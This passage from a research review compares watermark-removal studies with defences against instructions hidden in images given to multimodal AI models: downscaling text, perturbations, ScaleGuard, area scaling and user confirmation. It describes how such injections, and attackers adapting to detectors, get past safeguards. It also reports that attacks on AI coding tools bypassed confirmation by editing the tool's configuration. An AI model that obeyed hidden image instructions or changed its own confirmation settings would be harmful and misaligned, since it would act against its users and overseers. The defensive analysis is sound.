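| DWT-DCT | 3.2 levels | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| DWT-DCT-SVD | 3.2 levels | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| WatermarkDM | 4.2 levels | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| StegaStamp | 10 levels | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Tree-Ring | 68 levels | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

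The size of the mark explains much of this pattern. The four faintest watermarks were nearly undetectable after medium purification, while the two strongest remained easy to detect. Saberi and colleagues also prove a limit similar to the one in the regeneration proof, with a guarantee of removal that weakens as the mark grows relative to the noise.

Size is only part of the explanation, though. RivaGAN makes the smallest change of the six, yet it did slightly better than the two DWT-DCT watermarks at every setting. In WARP, InvisMark is the faintest watermark but still fairly robust on average. The size of a change also depends on where it is measured. StegaStamp changes the pixels far less than Tree-Ring does, but it changes a generative model's internal representation of the picture more than twice as much.

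The amount of noise is at least as likely as size to explain why diffusion purification looked weak in WARP and strong here. For MBRS, another watermark that Saberi and colleagues tested, AUROC was 0.91 after light purification and 0.61 after medium. The two studies also tested different sets of watermarks. Two of the six in the table are DWT-DCT methods, which do badly under most attacks in WARP, whereas WARP's averages include many newer and more robust designs.

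The different measures make the contrast harder to interpret. AUROC averages over every threshold, so it can stay high even when a detector with a strict limit on false alarms misses many marks. This may be why Tree-Ring looks so robust in the table, although a single regeneration hid more than a third of its marks in *WAVES*.

Neither WARP nor Saberi and colleagues tested injected instructions. Their results show that a method designed to remove adversarial perturbations may or may not remove watermarks, but a developer needs to know whether a method that removes watermarks also removes injected instructions. An instruction could well be easier to remove than a watermark, because it has no detector trained to tolerate errors.

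Purification also removes detail. Medium purification left pictures with a PSNR of about 26 dB, a typical change of 13 levels per pixel, which is more than StegaStamp adds. Saberi and colleagues warn that heavy purification may alter pictures too much for some uses. A holiday photo might still be usable, but a model could misread the small print on a scanned invoice.

### A perturbation and a watermark in the same picture

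Another experiment by Saberi and colleagues comes closer to a direct comparison, because each picture contained both a Tree-Ring watermark and an adversarial perturbation. They trained a substitute detector on 15,000 pictures, half of them marked, and used it to compute perturbations that made the real detector fail. They then processed the altered pictures to see whether detection recovered:

| Largest change to any pixel | AUROC, no processing | AUROC after JPEG | AUROC after medium purification |
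|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 8 levels | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 12 levels | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Scores near zero are worse than guesswork because the perturbations lowered the scores of marked pictures and raised those of unmarked ones.

For the faintest perturbation, purification undid most of the harm but left the watermark in the same picture readable, so the claim about removal fails here. The difference in size is a good explanation, since the perturbation changed each pixel by at most 4 levels, while Tree-Ring changes the whole composition of the picture. When the perturbation was two or three times as strong, purification no longer restored reliable detection.

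JPEG compression had almost no effect on the perturbation against Tree-Ring at any strength, whereas it mostly disabled the perturbation that Yang and colleagues used to change a model's task. The two results do not conflict, because the perturbation against Tree-Ring only had to disturb a detector, which is easier than producing a chosen answer.

Purification, however, made StegaStamp's watermark harder to detect. Perturbations of 4 levels did not affect its detector, but purifying the perturbed pictures lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.88. A defence applied to every upload can therefore do more harm than the attack it is meant to stop.

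### Defences tested on text that appears after shrinking

Zhao, Ji and colleagues did test defences against injected instructions on an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using pictures whose text appears only after shrinking. Success again meant that the model read the text, whether or not it obeyed.

| Defence | Pictures | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area resampling | 100 | 68% | 67% |
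| Median filtering | 100 | 68% | 67% |
| JPEG at quality 75, then area resampling | 100 | 68% | 69% |
| Blurring | 100 | 68% | 67% |
| Random masking with a majority vote | 100 | 68% | 68% |
| ScaleGuard | 70 | 61.4% | 24.3% |
| ScaleGuard, after the attack adapted to it | 40 | 42.5% | 15.0% |

The five general defences made no measurable difference. At least 94% of the pictures that worked without a defence still worked with one. This fits the idea that the hidden words are coarse shapes, which the defences mostly leave intact and might even make easier to read.

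How well random masking works depends heavily on the kind of signal. It can break up a pattern that depends on many exact pixel values, and a similar defence stopped nearly all of Yang and colleagues' perturbations on one collection of pictures. But people and models can read a word with some of its pixels missing. Watermark designers have used a related idea, dividing a picture's pixels into random subsets and combining the detector's results.

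Zhao, Ji and colleagues designed their own defence, ScaleGuard, which checks for the attack's characteristic inconsistency instead of destroying the signal. It compares the text in the full-size picture with the text in nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three resizing filters. It rejects the picture if words absent at full size appear consistently in the smaller versions.

The researchers set ScaleGuard's thresholds on 30 attack pictures and 30 clean ones, then tested it on 70 other attack pictures and 70 matching clean ones. It rejected 28 of the attack pictures and none of the clean ones, and successful attacks fell from 43 to 17. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but with only 70 clean pictures, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4%. At that rate, a large service would reject many clean pictures.

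The researchers next gave the attacker access to ScaleGuard. The attacker retrained the picture generator on eight pictures that had got past ScaleGuard, and the researchers then tested 40 new attack pictures. ScaleGuard rejected 11 of them, a smaller share than before, and again rejected none of 40 clean pictures. Successful attacks fell from 17 to 6.

The adapted attack was also weaker than the original without any defence, at 42.5% compared with 61.4%. Avoiding ScaleGuard may have made the words harder for the model to read, which would be a disadvantage for the attacker, but this is uncertain because the two tests used different pictures. The test was also mild, since a determined attacker could do more than one round of retraining on eight examples.

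The size of ScaleGuard's benefit depends on how strictly success is judged. The main judge gave credit for partial matches. Under a stricter judge that required an exact match, the attack's success rate was only 15.7% without a defence and 5.7% with ScaleGuard. For the adapted attack, the stricter judge counted 7 successes without ScaleGuard and 3 with it, too few to rule out chance.

ScaleGuard needs ten readings of every picture, and Zhao, Ji and colleagues do not report how long this takes. It also covers only one kind of injection. Neither text that is legible at full size nor a perturbation without letters triggers it. Watermark research has no close equivalent, because designers try to make a mark read the same at every size.

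### Defences against repeated queries

In *Fraternal Twins*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck applied a machine learning defence to watermarking and a watermarking defence to machine learning. Both worked, but against attackers who learn about a system by sending it many inputs.

Quiring, Arp and Rieck took a defence from machine learning that combines two kinds of classifier. An ordinary watermark detector decides only whether a picture is marked, and it does so even for an almost uniformly grey square. Attackers can therefore send it meaningless pictures and use the answers to find its decision boundary. Quiring, Arp and Rieck added a classifier that had learned what normal variations of the marked picture look like, including compressed, noisy and brightened copies. The combined detector gives random answers for any picture too different from these.

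The defence, which limits how unusual a picture can be, was tested on 50 small greyscale pictures against the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack. With a well-chosen limit, the attack badly degraded the picture and the watermark was still detectable. A looser limit let the attacker stay within the normal range and remove the watermark with little visible damage. A tighter limit risked rejecting legitimate pictures and could also give the attacker a new boundary to exploit.

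This defence would do little against a hidden instruction, because it detects pictures that look implausible, and someone planting an instruction usually wants the picture to look ordinary.

Quiring, Arp and Rieck took a defence from watermarking that keeps track of queries. Someone searching for a decision boundary has to send many inputs close to it, so a detector can count the queries that fall within a narrow margin around the boundary. The researchers added such margins to decision trees, simple classifiers that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The attacker wanted to copy the tree by working out its leaves, the end points that hold its answers.

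Without a defence, the attacker recovered every leaf of all five trees tested. When the system blocked anyone whose queries fell too often within the margins, the attacker recovered only 9 to 20% of the leaves. Ordinary queries never triggered the block.

An attacker who adapted by hiding each real query among 40 random ones recovered the whole of the smallest tree but only 8 to 48% of the other four. An attacker who already had half the training data could use it to make more convincing cover queries, and recovered all five trees in full.

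Query tracking addresses model theft and the gradual search for a weakness, but a finished injection may need only one upload. In the calendar leak that Trail of Bits demonstrated, the victim uploads the picture, so the victim's account would show one ordinary-looking file and no suspicious history.

Tracking queries might still help while an attacker is preparing. Trail of Bits had to probe each product to learn how it resized pictures, and some other attacks adjust a picture or its wording in response to the model's answers. A service could look for such sequences. But an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts, or compute the perturbation on an open model without contacting the service beforehand. It is also unclear where the margin would be for a multimodal model, because it can produce countless answers and has no single boundary.

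### Training against attacks

Another common defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a system on attacked inputs so that it learns to handle them. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) applied it to watermarks in *Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking* and found that the results depend on which half of the system is trained.

The AdvMark paper reports that training the embedder and detector of the MBRS watermark together made the watermark more robust, but the detector then read only 94% of the bits correctly in unattacked pictures. The paper attributes this loss to changes in the detector's decision boundary. AdvMark instead trains mainly the embedder, which learns to place each marked picture far from the boundary, and updates the detector only when accuracy under attack falls below 95%. This preserved accuracy on unattacked pictures, and accuracy under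 adversarial attack was up to 46% better than that of earlier methods.

Someone defending a multimodal model can't use most of this advantage. The watermark's owner controls the embedder and can make each picture easier to protect before releasing it, but a model's developer receives pictures from strangers and can change only the model, which corresponds to the detector. In AdvMark's experiments, training the detector reduced accuracy on unattacked pictures. A multimodal model might avoid this loss, but these results are no evidence that it could.

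### Resizing methods that resist manipulation

Some defences against hidden instructions change the resizing step, so they have no real counterpart in watermarking. If software shrinks a picture to an eighth of its width and height, each new pixel replaces 64 old ones. A method that copies one of the 64 lets an attacker control the result by changing that pixel alone. Area scaling gives all 64 equal weight, so to brighten the new pixel by 100 levels, an attacker would have to brighten the old ones by 100 levels on average, which would be just as visible in the original.

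*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) describes area scaling as an effective way to prevent these attacks, though it is slower than the vulnerable methods. Another option is to use neighbouring pixels to rebuild the ones an attacker could have changed. An attacker would then have to alter the neighbours too, which would make the change easier to see.

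Trail of Bits advises developers not to rely on finding the least vulnerable resizing method, noting that libraries implement the same method differently and that attacks are not limited to the three common methods it examined. It does not discuss area scaling, so its advice does not directly contradict the case for using that method. The tests by Zhao, Ji and colleagues are a stronger reason for caution, because area resampling and median filtering barely affected their attack. Area scaling prevents text from forming out of a few scattered pixels, but it cannot remove words that are already in the picture as coarse shapes.

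Rebuilding pixels can also damage the picture. *Adversarial RAW* (2022), which studied scaling attacks on raw camera-sensor data, concludes that median filtering and a second filter are not necessarily reliable defences. A good defence needs to restore the altered pixels without harming the clean ones, but a filter applied to the whole picture changes both.

Software can try to detect the attack rather than prevent it. Attackers who exploit uneven resizing have to change pixels at regular intervals, which leaves a repeating pattern. Quiring, Müller and Rieck can use the picture's sizes before and after shrinking to calculate where this pattern should appear in its frequency spectrum. They also tested methods that work directly on the pixels, such as comparing the picture with a filtered copy.

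When an attack replaced the whole picture, the frequency and pixel methods both detected 99 to 100% of cases. When it changed only a small area, the frequency method detected 90% and the pixel method at least three quarters. When attackers knew about the defence and adapted, the frequency method failed but the pixel method still worked, so the researchers recommend using both. Hidden text that covers only part of an image might be harder to detect than a completely replaced picture.

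A detector like this suits a service that cannot change its resizing software or wants to know who is attacking it. It would probably miss the pictures made by Zhao, Ji and colleagues, which do not seem to depend on regularly spaced pixels.

Trail of Bits prefers to limit the size of uploads so that the server doesn't have to shrink them. This preserves detail and means that shrinking on the server can't reveal hidden text. But users have to shrink large pictures themselves, and their phone or application may use a vulnerable method. The limit also doesn't stop perturbations that already work at full size.

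### Previews and confirmation

If a system does have to change a picture, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the version that the model receives, even in command-line tools and programming interfaces. A preview takes little work to add and removes no detail. It would probably have exposed the text in the calendar demonstration if the user had looked.

A preview is much less useful against a perturbation that contains no letters, because the user would see a normal picture. A preview also works only if someone looks at it, and an agent that works through hundreds of web pages may process pictures that nobody sees. Playing back a compressed recording would reveal a spoken command, but it might not reveal a perturbation that listeners hear only as poor quality.

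Trail of Bits considers secure system design the strongest defence, especially a rule that text in an image cannot start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. The rule applies only when the model acts, regardless of how the instruction reached it, so a more durable hidden signal does not help an attacker get around it.

A model connected to email or a calendar can do harm by following a hidden instruction, but its developer can limit that harm without removing the signal. This matters because compression has not reliably removed hidden instructions from images or audio. Watermarking has little use for this kind of defence because a detector only reads the watermark and does not act on it.

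Frequent confirmation requests also slow users down, and people who see many of them may start to approve them without reading. Confirmation protects only against actions, so it can't stop a hidden instruction from making the model give a false summary of a document. Trail of Bits does not measure how much harm confirmation prevents, so the case for it rests on how the attack works.

Attackers can also bypass the confirmation step. Trail of Bits notes that earlier attacks on AI coding tools did this by changing the tool's configuration. A developer who relies on confirmation therefore has to prevent the model from changing the setting that controls it.
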